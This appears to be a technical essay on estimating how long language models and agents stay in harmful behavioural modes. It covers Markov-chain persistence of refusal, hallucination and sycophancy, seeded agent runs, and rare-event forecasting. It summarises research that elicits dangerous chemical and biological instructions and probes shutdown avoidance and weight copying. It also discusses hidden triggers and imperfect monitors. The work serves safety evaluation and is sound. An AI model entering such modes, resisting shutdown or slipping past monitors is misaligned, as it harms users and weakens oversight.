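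The experiment used 100 conversations of 20 turns for each of the 18 pairs of model and dataset, with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The table gives averages over the three models, with the gap and relaxation time calculated from the trace.

| Dataset | Behaviour | Stays absent | Stays present | Trace | Gap | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Hallucination | 0.38 | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.1 turns |
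| TriviaQA | Hallucination | 0.68 | 0.44 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.1 turns |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 0.43 | 2.3 turns |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusal | 0.70 | 0.89 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 2.4 turns |
| S-pos | Sycophancy | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.5 turns |
| S-neg | Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1.2 turns |

The mean trace is 1.31. Refusal has the highest traces, at about 1.58, and hallucination the lowest, at about 1.12. Even a chain with a trace of 1.59 is far from metastable. Its relaxation time is 2.4 turns, so only 7% of the effect of the starting label remains after five turns. A relaxation time of 100 turns would require a trace of 1.99.

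Refusals on Do-Not-Answer come in runs of about 9 turns (1/0.11). Part of that length comes from the high refusal rate, since the models refused 73% of those requests and independent answers at that rate would produce runs of 3.7 turns. Runs in which the model keeps answering requests it should refuse matter most for safety. They last 3.3 turns on average, compared with 1.4 if answers were independent.

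Simhi and colleagues cite individual self-transition rates as evidence of strong carryover, even in some cases where the trace is close to 1. This is a mistake, because a common behaviour has a high self-transition rate whether or not it persists. On S-neg, 89% of non-sycophantic answers are followed by another, but about 87% of all answers are non-sycophantic, so a non-sycophantic answer raises the chance that the next one is too by only about two percentage points.

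They also tested two closed models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the hallucination and sycophancy datasets. They left out refusal because the companies' own filters would have interfered. The traces ranged from 0.99 to 1.40, so the longest relaxation time was 1.7 turns.

### Labelling errors hide persistence

Simhi and colleagues labelled answers by searching for key phrases, and about 6.5% of the labels were wrong. Besides imitating extra memory, random errors lower the trace, because they create false transitions in the middle of real episodes. Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Let p be the true prevalence and q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e the share of turns with a harmful label. Then

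measured eigenvalue = true eigenvalue × (1 − 2e)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)).

The damage is worst for rare, long-lived modes:

| True prevalence | True relaxation time | Measured with 1% errors | Measured with 6.5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 turns | 3.5 turns | 1.7 turns |
| 1% | 100 turns | 1.9 turns | 1.1 turns |

If 1% of turns are harmful and each turn has a 6.5% chance of being mislabelled, false alarms outnumber correctly labelled harmful turns by about seven to one. These false alarms are scattered at random, so an analyst would conclude that the behaviour hardly persists.

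The same formula gives a rough correction for the refusal results. If 6.5% of the Do-Not-Answer labels were wrong at random, the true trace would be about 1.85 instead of 1.59. The relaxation time would then be about 7 turns, which is still short but nearly three times the uncorrected figure.

Misclassification also distorts estimates of persistence in employment surveys. Keane and Sauer (2007), in *Implications of Classification Error for the Dynamics of Female Labor Supply*, cite an estimate that 1.5% of employed people and 4% of unemployed people have the wrong status recorded. When they allowed for a fairly small amount of such error in an existing model, they inferred more persistence in women's true employment and overturned one of the earlier study's main conclusions. They also allow misreporting to persist, which can push the estimate the other way. Errors in classifying a model's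 replies could persist too. Simhi and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "do not", so a model that answered several similar questions with advice such as "do not share your password" would appear to refuse each time.

*Bias correction of two‐state latent Markov process parameter estimates under misclassification* (Rosychuk and Thompson, 2003) shows how to correct the transition estimates using error rates measured by checking both labels by hand. Another correction doesn't need the error rates. Independent errors shrink the correlation between labels by the same factor at every lag, so dividing the correlation at lag two by the correlation at lag one recovers the true eigenvalue. For the chain in the first row of the table, 6.5% errors reduce the correlation to 0.34 at lag two and 0.42 at lag one, and their ratio is the correct 0.8. The ratio is noisy in small samples, and it rises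 if the harmful label covers several hidden modes.

### Similar questions imitate persistence

A trace above 1 shows that the previous label helps predict the next one, but the previous answer may not have influenced the next. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, studied the same ambiguity in employment records. People who had a job last year are more likely to have one this year. Working may have changed their prospects, which Heckman calls true state dependence. It's also possible that they differ from other people in ways that the data don't record but that affect their chances of having a job in both years, which he calls spurious state dependence.

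Heckman illustrates the possibilities with urns of red and black balls. If each person's urn has a different but fixed mix, past draws reveal the mix without changing it. If every red draw adds more red balls, past draws affect later ones. Persistence can also appear when someone swaps part of each urn's contents at random after every draw, regardless of the colour drawn. Recent draws then predict the next one better than old draws, even though no draw affects later ones.

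The conversations in *Old Habits Die Hard* resemble the urn with random swaps. Simhi and colleagues ordered the questions by starting from a random one and repeatedly adding the most similar unused one, then used consecutive stretches of the list as conversations. The topic therefore changes slowly, and so does the chance of a refusal.

A model with no memory can produce the refusal result for Do-Not-Answer. Suppose it refuses 98% of clearly dangerous requests and 10% of borderline ones, whatever it did before. Suppose also that 7% of dangerous requests are followed by a borderline one, and 18% of borderline requests are followed by a dangerous one. This model refuses 73% of requests and has a trace of 1.60, almost the same as the measured values. If the requests came in random order, its trace would be 1.

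Simhi and colleagues ran that comparison. The table sets it beside their same-question control, mentioned earlier.

| Dataset | Similar questions in a row | Shuffled questions | Same question, different previous label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| SORRY-Bench | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| S-pos | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
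| S-neg | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Shuffling cuts the mean trace from 1.31 to 1.06, which removes about four fifths of the excess over 1. Simhi and colleagues conclude that carryover needs a coherent conversation, since an unrelated question may break the influence of earlier answers. But shuffling could also have this effect if similarity between neighbouring questions had caused most of the persistence. They got similar results when they alternated between two topics, but that experiment is ambiguous in the same way, because alternating removes both the coherence and the similarity between neighbours.

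The fixed-question control is better at separating the two explanations. The last column gives the trace, which is the sum of the printed self-transition rates and ranges from 1.03 to 1.20. The largest trace would mean a relaxation time of 1.25 turns. Do-Not-Answer has the highest trace in the original data but one of the lowest in the control, where S-pos has the highest.

This control covers only Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the other columns average three models. It also uses a smaller pool of 200 questions per dataset, keeps only the questions that followed both kinds of answer, and has no error bars. Judging by the main results, the row labels for the two rates seem to be swapped, but this doesn't affect their sum. The experimenters also didn't choose the previous label. A conversation in which the model has just refused probably contains more dangerous requests, and those requests may make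 the model more cautious whether or not it refused them.

Conversation history still has some influence. Depending on the dataset, 9% to 33% of the questions that appeared in several conversations with similar neighbours received both labels. The models always picked the most likely token, so chance can explain little of this, and the different contexts must have mattered. A model could also react against its earlier answers, so this doesn't show that a behaviour makes its own repetition more likely. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish causality.

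The paper offers a possible mechanism inside the models. For each dataset, it averages the internal activations at the start of answers with the behaviour and of answers without it, then measures the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 pairs, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78, and the paper describes the models as geometrically trapped by their history. However, shuffling the questions removed most of the persistence but barely changed the angles, which counts against this interpretation. For Llama on SORRY-Bench, the angle was 67 degrees before shuffling and 69 after. The angle probably measures how distinctly a model represents refusing and answering, which need not affect how long it keeps doing either.

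### Replaying the same input after different histories

With existing logs, it helps to estimate the rates separately for each task, as described earlier. Heckman similarly recommends giving each person a separate baseline. In his data on married women, past employment still mattered after such adjustments, but estimates that handled the differences between women badly greatly overstated its effect. With an AI model, the analyst can also give the same model the same input after two different histories, an experiment that an economist can't run with people.

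1. Choose a turn at which the model sometimes behaves harmfully, and sample replies until there is at least one harmful and one ordinary reply.
2. Continue both versions of the conversation with exactly the same next input.
3. Sample many replies in each version and compare the shares that are harmful.
4. Repeat with other starting points and inputs, and average the differences.

The average difference in the rate of harmful replies is the causal counterpart of the second eigenvalue. Suppose 24% of replies are harmful after a harmful turn and 9% after an ordinary one. The difference of 0.15 corresponds to a relaxation time of 1.2 turns. In a two-state chain, the difference should shrink to about 0.02 (0.15²) after one more exchange. If it were still 0.12, something the labels don't record would be making the behaviour persist. For an agent with memory files, the tester can swap the conversation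 and the files separately to find out which is responsible.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this test for arithmetic errors. Models had to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. The researchers replaced the earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any decline in accuracy came from the length of the conversation alone. Adding errors lowered accuracy further, so past mistakes caused new ones. Large models performed well with long, error-free histories but were still less accurate when the history contained errors.

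Qwen3 models that reason before answering showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This result alone does not show that reasoning solves the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models the same problems with either a clean context or one or two failed solutions in it. The failed solutions typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. On a set of hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one failed draft reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 52% to 18%, but GPT-5's only from 89% to 88%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. The findings may differ because Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models worked on each new turn without looking back at their earlier answers, whereas Cheng and colleagues told theirs to check a failed attempt at the same problem.

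The content of a reply may also persist regardless of its quality. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) measures how closely a model's final answer resembles its previous reply, and finds about the same similarity whether the earlier conversation was good or bad. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares agents in identical situations and finds that those with longer histories imitate their own past replies more. An exit rate estimated from short conversations may therefore be too high for long ones.

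None of these experiments involves a model deliberately doing harm, so they can't give a relaxation time for that behaviour. Invented histories have a further weakness, because a model may react differently to text it would never have written. Sampling both replies from the model avoids this problem, but if the behaviour is rare, it may take thousands of attempts to get one harmful reply.

### Fitting regimes to internal activations

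Labels can only record behaviour that shows in the text. Researchers can instead look for modes in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. In a regime-switching model, the activations follow one of several simple rules at each step, and a hidden Markov chain determines which rule applies.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted such a model to eight language models reasoning through benchmark questions. They recorded the activations at the end of each sentence and kept the 40 directions with the most variance, which accounted for about half of the total. In each regime, the change from one sentence to the next is a linear function of the current position plus random noise. To fit the model, they used the current rules to estimate how likely each regime was at every sentence, then used those probabilities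 to re-estimate the rules and the transition matrix, and repeated both steps until the estimates settled.

Statistical criteria favoured four regimes. On new data, the model explained 68% of the variance in the next sentence's activations, compared with 51% for a single linear rule. The paper's table of simplified models lists a different score for the full model, 74%, and 58% for a version with one regime and the same 40 directions. In both comparisons, switching between regimes adds about 16 percentage points. A model fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems explained 73% of the variance on the same task and 65% on another task, but only 48% when applied to Mistral-7B.

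This is good evidence that one linear rule is too simple, but weak evidence for long-lived modes, because several linear rules can also approximate a single curved rule in a system with no separate modes. The main data set has about 40,000 transitions in 9,800 reasoning traces, or roughly four per trace, which is too few to observe long stays in a mode. Carson and Reisizadeh report neither the transition matrix nor the dwell times, so readers can't calculate the spectral gap.

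Their case study on misinformation comes closer to a harmful mode. They inserted misleading prompts into the reasoning of Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B, and asked the models after each of about 50 steps whether the false claim was true. The models mostly either kept rejecting the claim or switched sharply to accepting it. A three-regime model predicted the final belief correctly 88% of the time for Llama and 85% for Gemma. But the inserted prompts caused the switches, and the researchers did not remove the prompts to see whether the false belief lasted.

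Harrasse and colleagues report spectral gaps, averaged over datasets, of 0.07 to 0.12 for four reasoning models and 0.14 to 0.24 for the corresponding base models. The relaxation times are therefore about 8 to 14 sentences for the reasoning models and 4 to 7 for the base models. Some of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Shuffling the sentences sharply reduced the persistence, so the regimes depend on the order of the reasoning. That order may explain much of the slow mixing, since a solution usually moves from setting up the problem to calculating and then to the answer. A trace that passes through each stage once can have a small fitted gap without getting stuck in any of them.

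Two common assumptions limit how far an analyst can interpret such a fit. First, the standard model assumes geometric dwell times, so finding them in the fitted model is no evidence that real stays are memoryless. *Bayesian Sparse Vector Autoregressive Switching Models* (2023) attributes this assumption to computational convenience, and semi-Markov models allow other dwell times. Second, the standard model lets the next regime depend only on the current one. In *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2016), Linderman, Blei and colleagues let the next regime also depend on the system's current position, which can reveal the conditions that bring on a regime.

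A regime is useful for studying harm only if it predicts harm better than the visible text does. In a similar study of wrong answers, Harrasse and colleagues identified regimes that were more common in failed solutions. They then started four solutions to each problem and continued only the most promising one before generating fresh attempts. This beat a standard method of combining several answers in 11 of 12 tests, by an average of 4.5 percentage points over all 12. They chose among the partial solutions using a score that combined time spent in failure-prone regimes with three other measures, so the gain can't be credited to the regimes alone.

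## Estimating a mode that testing almost never reaches

Counting transitions, as in the trace estimator, works when a log contains both kinds of behaviour many times. A harmful mode that takes up one step in a million may not appear in the log, and the analyst then doesn't know how often the agent enters the mode or how long it stays there. Testers can measure the length of a stay by starting runs inside the mode, but the entry rate is much harder to estimate.

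### How long the log has to be

Hsu and colleagues use two very similar chains to show why the spectral gap can't be estimated from a short log. Suppose two agents each enter a harmful mode with probability 0.000001 per step. The first agent almost always leaves at the next step, so its gap is 1. The second leaves with probability 0.5, so its gap is about 0.5. Their logs look the same until the first harmful step, and a run of 250,000 steps that starts in ordinary behaviour has a 78% chance of containing no harmful step. From such a run, any estimator must give the same answer for both agents, so it is wrong by about 0.25 or more for at least one of them.

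Let π_min be the long-run fraction of steps a chain spends in its rarest state. For every estimator that uses at most 1/(4π_min) steps, there is a two-state chain for which the estimated spectral gap is off by at least 1/8 with probability at least 3/8. If π_min is one in a million, that limit is 250,000 steps.

The argument works for other exit rates too. An agent whose episodes last 10,000 steps on average could produce the same clean log, so the log contains no information about how long an episode would last.

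For a reversible chain, a log of about 1/(γ\*π_min) steps is enough to estimate the absolute gap γ\*, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For the earlier agent with long episodes, which had a gap of 0.01 and a prevalence of 0.1%, this is 100,000 steps. That is almost exactly the mean time between the starts of its episodes, so the theorem in effect requires the log to contain enough episodes. With k episodes, the relative error in the exit rate is about 1/√k, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 episodes, or 10 million steps.

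Long logs may be necessary even when no state is rare. If one of d similar states is about half as easy to leave as the others, it can halve the gap, and an analyst can't detect this from a log that never visits that state. Hsu and colleagues prove that in such cases the analyst needs on the order of d × ln(d)/γ\* steps. With 1,000 states and a gap of 0.01, that is about 690,000 steps, up to a constant factor.

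### Skipping steps to measure a small gap

The first estimator that Hsu and colleagues proposed needs about 1/(γ\*³π_min) steps, or a billion for the agent with long episodes. It computes the gap from single steps, and if the true gap is 0.01, an error of 0.01 makes the estimate useless.

*Estimating the Spectral Gap of a Reversible Markov Chain from a Short Trajectory* (Levin and Peres, 2016) reduced the requirement to 1/(γ\*π_min) by skipping steps. Keeping only every k-th step gives a chain with a gap of 1 − (1 − γ\*)^k. The method doubles k until the estimated gap of this skipped chain exceeds 0.31, then converts that estimate back into one for γ\*. If the original gap is 0.01, the method typically stops at k = 64, where the skipped chain has a gap of 0.474. An error of 0.01 in estimating that gap changes the final estimate only from 0.0100 to 0.0103.

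This result shows how the required log length grows, but it is a poor guide to the actual number of steps because the proof uses a constant above 20,000 and several logarithmic factors. Levin and Peres prove no guarantee for shorter logs.

### A confidence interval from one log

These error formulas contain γ\* and π_min, which the analyst doesn't know. A log could look fine and still come from a chain with a tiny gap. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem with a procedure that uses only the observed counts:

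1. Estimate each transition probability from the counts, adding 1/d to each count so that no estimate is zero.
2. Calculate an error limit for each estimate. Because of the Markov property, this limit depends on how often the log visits the present state and not on how fast the chain mixes.
3. Find the stationary distribution of the estimated matrix and use it to make the matrix symmetric. Small errors in a symmetric matrix cause only small errors in its eigenvalues.
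4. Compute the gap and combine the error limits into an interval around it.

The width of the interval shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the log's length. An analyst can also repeat the procedure whenever the log doubles, using a stricter confidence level each time, and stop once the interval is narrow enough.

When harm is rare, the guarantee needs a lot of data to be useful. For the agent with long episodes, a log of 10 million steps contains about 10,000 harmful steps and 100 exits. At 95% confidence, the procedure's error limit for the exit rate is about 0.011, which is larger than the exit rate of 0.01. A standard binomial interval for the same counts runs from 0.008 to 0.012, so it is far more useful for a two-state chain, although it relies on an approximation.

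If the log never visits the harmful state, the procedure estimates an exit rate of 0.5 for a two-state chain, which comes entirely from the 1/d in the first step. The error bound is infinite, so the analyst can tell that the estimate is uninformative, but only because they listed the harmful state in advance. If they didn't think to list it, the interval may be narrow and still miss the true gap.

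### Estimation without reversibility

Estimating the gap of an irreversible chain is harder because its transition matrix can't be made symmetric without changing its eigenvalues. In the first version of their paper, Hsu and colleagues pointed out that a direct approach would give an interval that shrinks only as n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the length of the log and d is the number of states. With ten states, halving the interval's width would take about a million times as much data.

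Wolfer and Kontorovich instead estimate the pseudo-spectral gap γ_ps, which takes about 1/(γ_ps³π_min) steps. They leave open whether the cube is necessary. The skipping method relies on an exact formula for the skipped chain's gap, and the pseudo-spectral gap has no such formula.

Wolfer (2019), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Ergodic Markov Chains from a Single Trajectory*, estimates the mixing time without using eigenvalues. The method starts two copies of the chain in different states and asks how far apart their distributions can still be after s steps. Let κ_s be the largest such total variation distance over all pairs of starting states, and let c be the largest value of (1 − κ_s)/s over all s. Then

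0.5/c ≤ mixing time ≤ 2.39/c.

For the agent with long episodes, c is 0.01, so the mixing time is between 50 and 239 steps. This range is narrower than the 69 to 830 steps derived from the relaxation time. The confidence interval for c depends on the number of visits to the least-visited state, so rare harm makes c hard to estimate too.

The table applies the four results to the agent with long episodes, where t is the mixing time. All of the numbers omit constant and logarithmic factors.

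| Quantity | Chains covered | Length that suffices | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, from single steps | Reversible | 1/(γ\*³π_min) | 1 billion steps |
| Gap, with skipped steps | Reversible | 1/(γ\*π_min) | 100,000 steps |
| Pseudo-spectral gap | All that mix | 1/(γ_ps³π_min) | 127 million steps |
| Mixing time, within a factor of 3 | All that mix | d × t²/π_min | 38 million steps |

### Measuring the exit rate by seeding

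All these results assume that the analyst has one long log and can't intervene. Hsu et al. and Wolfer and Kontorovich both note that the problem becomes much easier if the analyst can restart the chain from any chosen state. Testers can often do this with an AI agent. They can seed a test run, which means starting it inside a rare mode instead of waiting for the system to enter that mode. For example, a tester might restore the context, memory files and environment from a recorded harmful step, or write a harmful goal into the agent's plan.

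If seeded runs contain 10,000 harmful steps and 100 exits, the estimated exit rate is 0.01, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.012. If 0.1% of steps in an ordinary log are harmful, the log would need 10 million steps to give the same precision.

In a two-state chain with rare harm, the gap is close to the exit rate, so these runs also give a good estimate of the gap. This doesn't contradict the lower bound from Hsu and colleagues, because their tester can choose the starting state but doesn't know which of the two states is rare.

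Seeding doesn't help estimate the entry rate, because once a seeded run has returned to ordinary behaviour, it is no more likely than any other run to enter the mode naturally.

### When the log contains no entries

If the entry rate is a, the chance of seeing no entry in n ordinary steps is (1 − a)^n, which equals 5% when a is about 3/n. So after 300,000 ordinary steps without an entry, the 95% upper limit on the entry rate is about 0.00001, but the true rate could be a thousand times lower, or zero.

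Combining this limit with a seeded exit rate of 0.01 caps the prevalence:

prevalence ≤ 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.1%.

If the exit rate is at the lower end of its interval, 0.008, the cap rises to 0.12%. The next table shows how strongly the cap depends on the exit rate.

| Ordinary steps without an entry | Upper limit on a | Cap if b = 0.5 | Cap if b = 0.01 | Cap if b = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
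| 3,000 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 9.1% | 91% |
| 30,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02% | 1.0% | 50% |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 9.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The limit on a assumes that the monitor would have noticed every entry. If it catches only half, the limit doubles. The calculation also treats every step as an independent trial. Suppose the 300,000 steps come from 300 sessions, and something about the task decides at the start whether the agent will turn harmful. Then there are only 300 trials, and the tester can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of sessions involve such a task.

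### Where seeding goes wrong

A seeded state may differ from the states that the agent reaches by itself, and this can make the predicted prevalence very inaccurate. The earlier agent with slips and entrenched episodes has an entry rate of 0.001 and a prevalence of 1.2%. If the tester seeds runs with a single harmful message, those runs may all behave like slips and end with probability 0.5 per step. The predicted prevalence would then be 0.2%, about a sixth of the true value. If the tester instead writes the harmful goal into the plan, every run behaves like an entrenched episode, and the prediction is 9.1%.

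Copying real harmful steps from a log is better, but testers who want to measure the length of a typical episode should copy the first harmful step of each episode. Most of this agent's harmful steps belong to entrenched episodes, so runs that start from randomly chosen harmful steps would stay harmful for 85 steps on average, seven times as long as a new episode.

The cap also fails if nobody has seeded one of the harmful modes. Suppose there is a second mode with an exit rate of 0.0001, alongside the one with an exit rate of 0.01. A clean log of 300,000 steps still limits the total entry rate to about 0.00001, provided the monitor would recognise both modes. But if all entries lead to the longer-lived mode, the prevalence could be as high as 9.1%. If a mode has no exit, no cap below 100% holds in the long run. At the same entry rate, an agent would have a 63% chance of entering it within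 100,000 steps.

### Forecasting the riskiest queries

We can learn about the probability of entering a rare mode even if testing never reaches it. A query that gets a harmless reply today may still have a 1% or a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's elicitation probability. The paper's method measures it for a small set of queries and uses the results to forecast the highest value in a much larger set.

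The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line relating each of these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extend the line to rarer queries.

Along the line, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Suppose the fit gives 10^−6 as the worst elicitation probability to expect in 100 queries and 10^−4 as the worst in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast is 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and 10^−1.78, or 1.7%, for 100,000.

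They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. Most of the tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can compute it in a single pass. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

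Larger evaluation sets made the forecasts more accurate. With 900 queries and a target of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. In a smaller test that sampled full replies and checked them for a key ingredient, the average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude. Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05. It rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the evaluation set had made the harmful answer the more likely one.

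Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The probability that at least one query produces the harmful behaviour can be high even if each query is very unlikely to do so. With 100,000 independent queries, each with a probability of 0.00001, it is 63%. When researchers forecast this probability from 1,000 queries, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude.

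The forecasts assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. That prediction fails if the lake has a sudden cold layer. A trigger (an input feature that switches a behaviour on) could make a forecast fail in the same way if no tested query comes close to containing it.

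### Importance sampling and its competitors

A tester who controls the inputs can search for the rare output directly. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply when, and only when, a certain phrase appears, and the phrase occurs in one input in a million. The tester can put the phrase in half of the test inputs and then correct for its higher frequency, a method called importance sampling. Inputs with the phrase are now 500,000 times as common as in reality, so each harmful reply counts as 1/500,000 of one. A test of 100 inputs would produce about 50 harmful replies, giving an estimate of (50/500,000)/100, or one in a million. The hard part is finding inputs that produce the rare output.

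In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two versions of importance sampling on small language models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a given token would be the model's first choice for random inputs, such as strings of Python code that end in a colon. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had a budget of about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to be useful.

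One version adjusts the probability of each input token separately, using gradients to estimate which tokens raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. Wu and Hilton also tested two methods that don't require any examples of the target output. One splits each of the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The other fits a normal curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score.

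The table converts their average squared errors into a typical factor by which the estimates were off.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

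The random walk did best on the largest model, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. Even so, its estimates were typically off by a factor of five.

These numbers overstate how well the methods work, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to tokens whose true probabilities they knew. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that a tester wouldn't have these probabilities in practice. It also reports that importance sampling often returns exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it never finds an input that produces them, so an estimate of zero is not evidence that the behaviour can't happen.

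Their alternative divides the rare event into easier stages. The method starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest with small random changes, and repeats. If a tenth survive each of nine stages, the estimated probability is 0.1^9, or one in a billion. On the one-layer and four-layer models, this method did better than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. Recombination tends to overestimate, so it can do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily. That bias may be acceptable when the rare event is catastrophic harm.

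### Sampling whole completions

A harmful act usually takes more than one token. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of rare 100-token completions from TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories. It used very hard-to-read text as a harmless stand-in for unwanted behaviour.

The method favours rare completions by multiplying each one's probability by e^(−λφ), where φ is the readability score and λ sets the strength and direction of the bias. To sample from the new distribution, it cuts a completion at a random point, has the model rewrite the rest, and keeps or rejects the result according to the change in score. In an example from Dorman and colleagues' conference slides, a rewrite that raises the score from −3.86 to 2.26 is always kept, while one that lowers it from 2.26 to 0.91 has an 87% chance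 of being kept. The team sampled at ten bias strengths in each direction and combined the samples, weighting them to recover the model's original distribution.

With about the same 400 million generated tokens, this method reached probabilities many orders of magnitude lower than direct sampling did. The slides report an improvement of a factor of 10^8. The confidence intervals in the tails were also much narrower, but doubling the length of the runs changed some of the tail estimates by nearly their full size. Dorman and colleagues conclude that those estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. Many of the hardest completions were one syllable repeated dozens of times, and the model gave these a surprisingly high probability.

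The sampler is itself a Markov chain, so it can get stuck. Dorman and colleagues discard samples that fail a convergence test, but such a test can't detect a kind of completion that no run found. Their method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. A label that is 1 for the rare harmful completions and 0 for all others doesn't guide the sampler towards the harmful ones, so the tester would have to find a smoother substitute, such as a classifier's estimate of how close a completion is to being harmful.

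### From a rare output to an entry rate

The probability of a harmful output differs from the entry rate into a lasting mode, because many harmful outputs don't start one. For the agent with slips and entrenched episodes, only a tenth of the entries into harm begin an entrenched episode, so the entry rate into the lasting mode is 0.0001 instead of 0.001.

The result also depends on which contexts the tester samples from. For the agent with long episodes, the chance that the next step is harmful is 0.00001 from an ordinary context (the entry rate) and 0.001 from a context chosen at random from a long deployment log (the prevalence). The prevalence is higher because some of the logged contexts are already in the harmful mode. Starting from fresh prompts avoids confusing the two, but it misses entries that happen only after a long session or an unusual tool result.

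An estimate based on one specific output can also be far too low. As Jones and colleagues point out, a model can describe the same dangerous recipe in many ways, and the probability of one wording leaves out the others. An agent might also enter a harmful mode without producing a harmful output, for example by writing an innocent-looking note that changes what it does ten steps later.

An analyst could estimate the entry rate more accurately by combining rare-event sampling with seeding. The analyst would use importance sampling from ordinary contexts to collect harmful outputs, each with a weight that reflects its natural probability, then let the agent continue normally from each one and record how long the harm lasts. Suppose the outputs have a total probability of 0.00002 per step, and a quarter of them by weight lead to harm that lasts more than 20 steps. The entry rate into the lasting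 mode is then about 0.000005. If those episodes last 100 steps on average, they add about 0.05% to the prevalence. Because the weights reflect how often each entry occurs naturally, this method avoids the main weakness of hand-written seeds. Jones and colleagues, Wu and Hilton, and Dorman and colleagues did not run such continuations, so how well this works for a real agent is unknown.

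## Measuring whether a model returns to its usual behaviour

Seeded runs measure how long an agent stays in a harmful mode. In a related experiment, the tester disturbs a system that is behaving normally, for example with a manipulative user or an unusual topic. The tester then removes the disturbance and measures how far the system is from its normal behaviour at each later step. If the distance shrinks by a constant factor per step, that factor estimates an eigenvalue of the chain. Most published experiments on language models do only part of this, so their results on "drift" and "recovery" rarely give a spectral gap directly.

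### Push, release and compare

The experiment needs a control group, because behaviour may change over a conversation even without a push. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) compares two versions of a conversation. In one, the user's messages become more personal over seven turns and then go back to small talk. In the other, they are small talk throughout. At each later turn, the model receives an equally shallow message in both versions, and the experimenters measure the difference between its replies. Dividing this difference by its value at turn seven gives the retention ratio, which is 1 if the whole effect remains and 0 if none does.

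In a two-state chain, the difference between the groups shrinks by the second eigenvalue at every step, so k steps after the push

retention ratio = (1 − a − b)^k.

Suppose 62% of the pushed conversations and 2% of the controls are harmful when the push ends, a difference of 60 percentage points. If the difference is 19.7 points five turns later, the retention ratio is 0.328. Its fifth root is 0.8, so the gap is 0.2.

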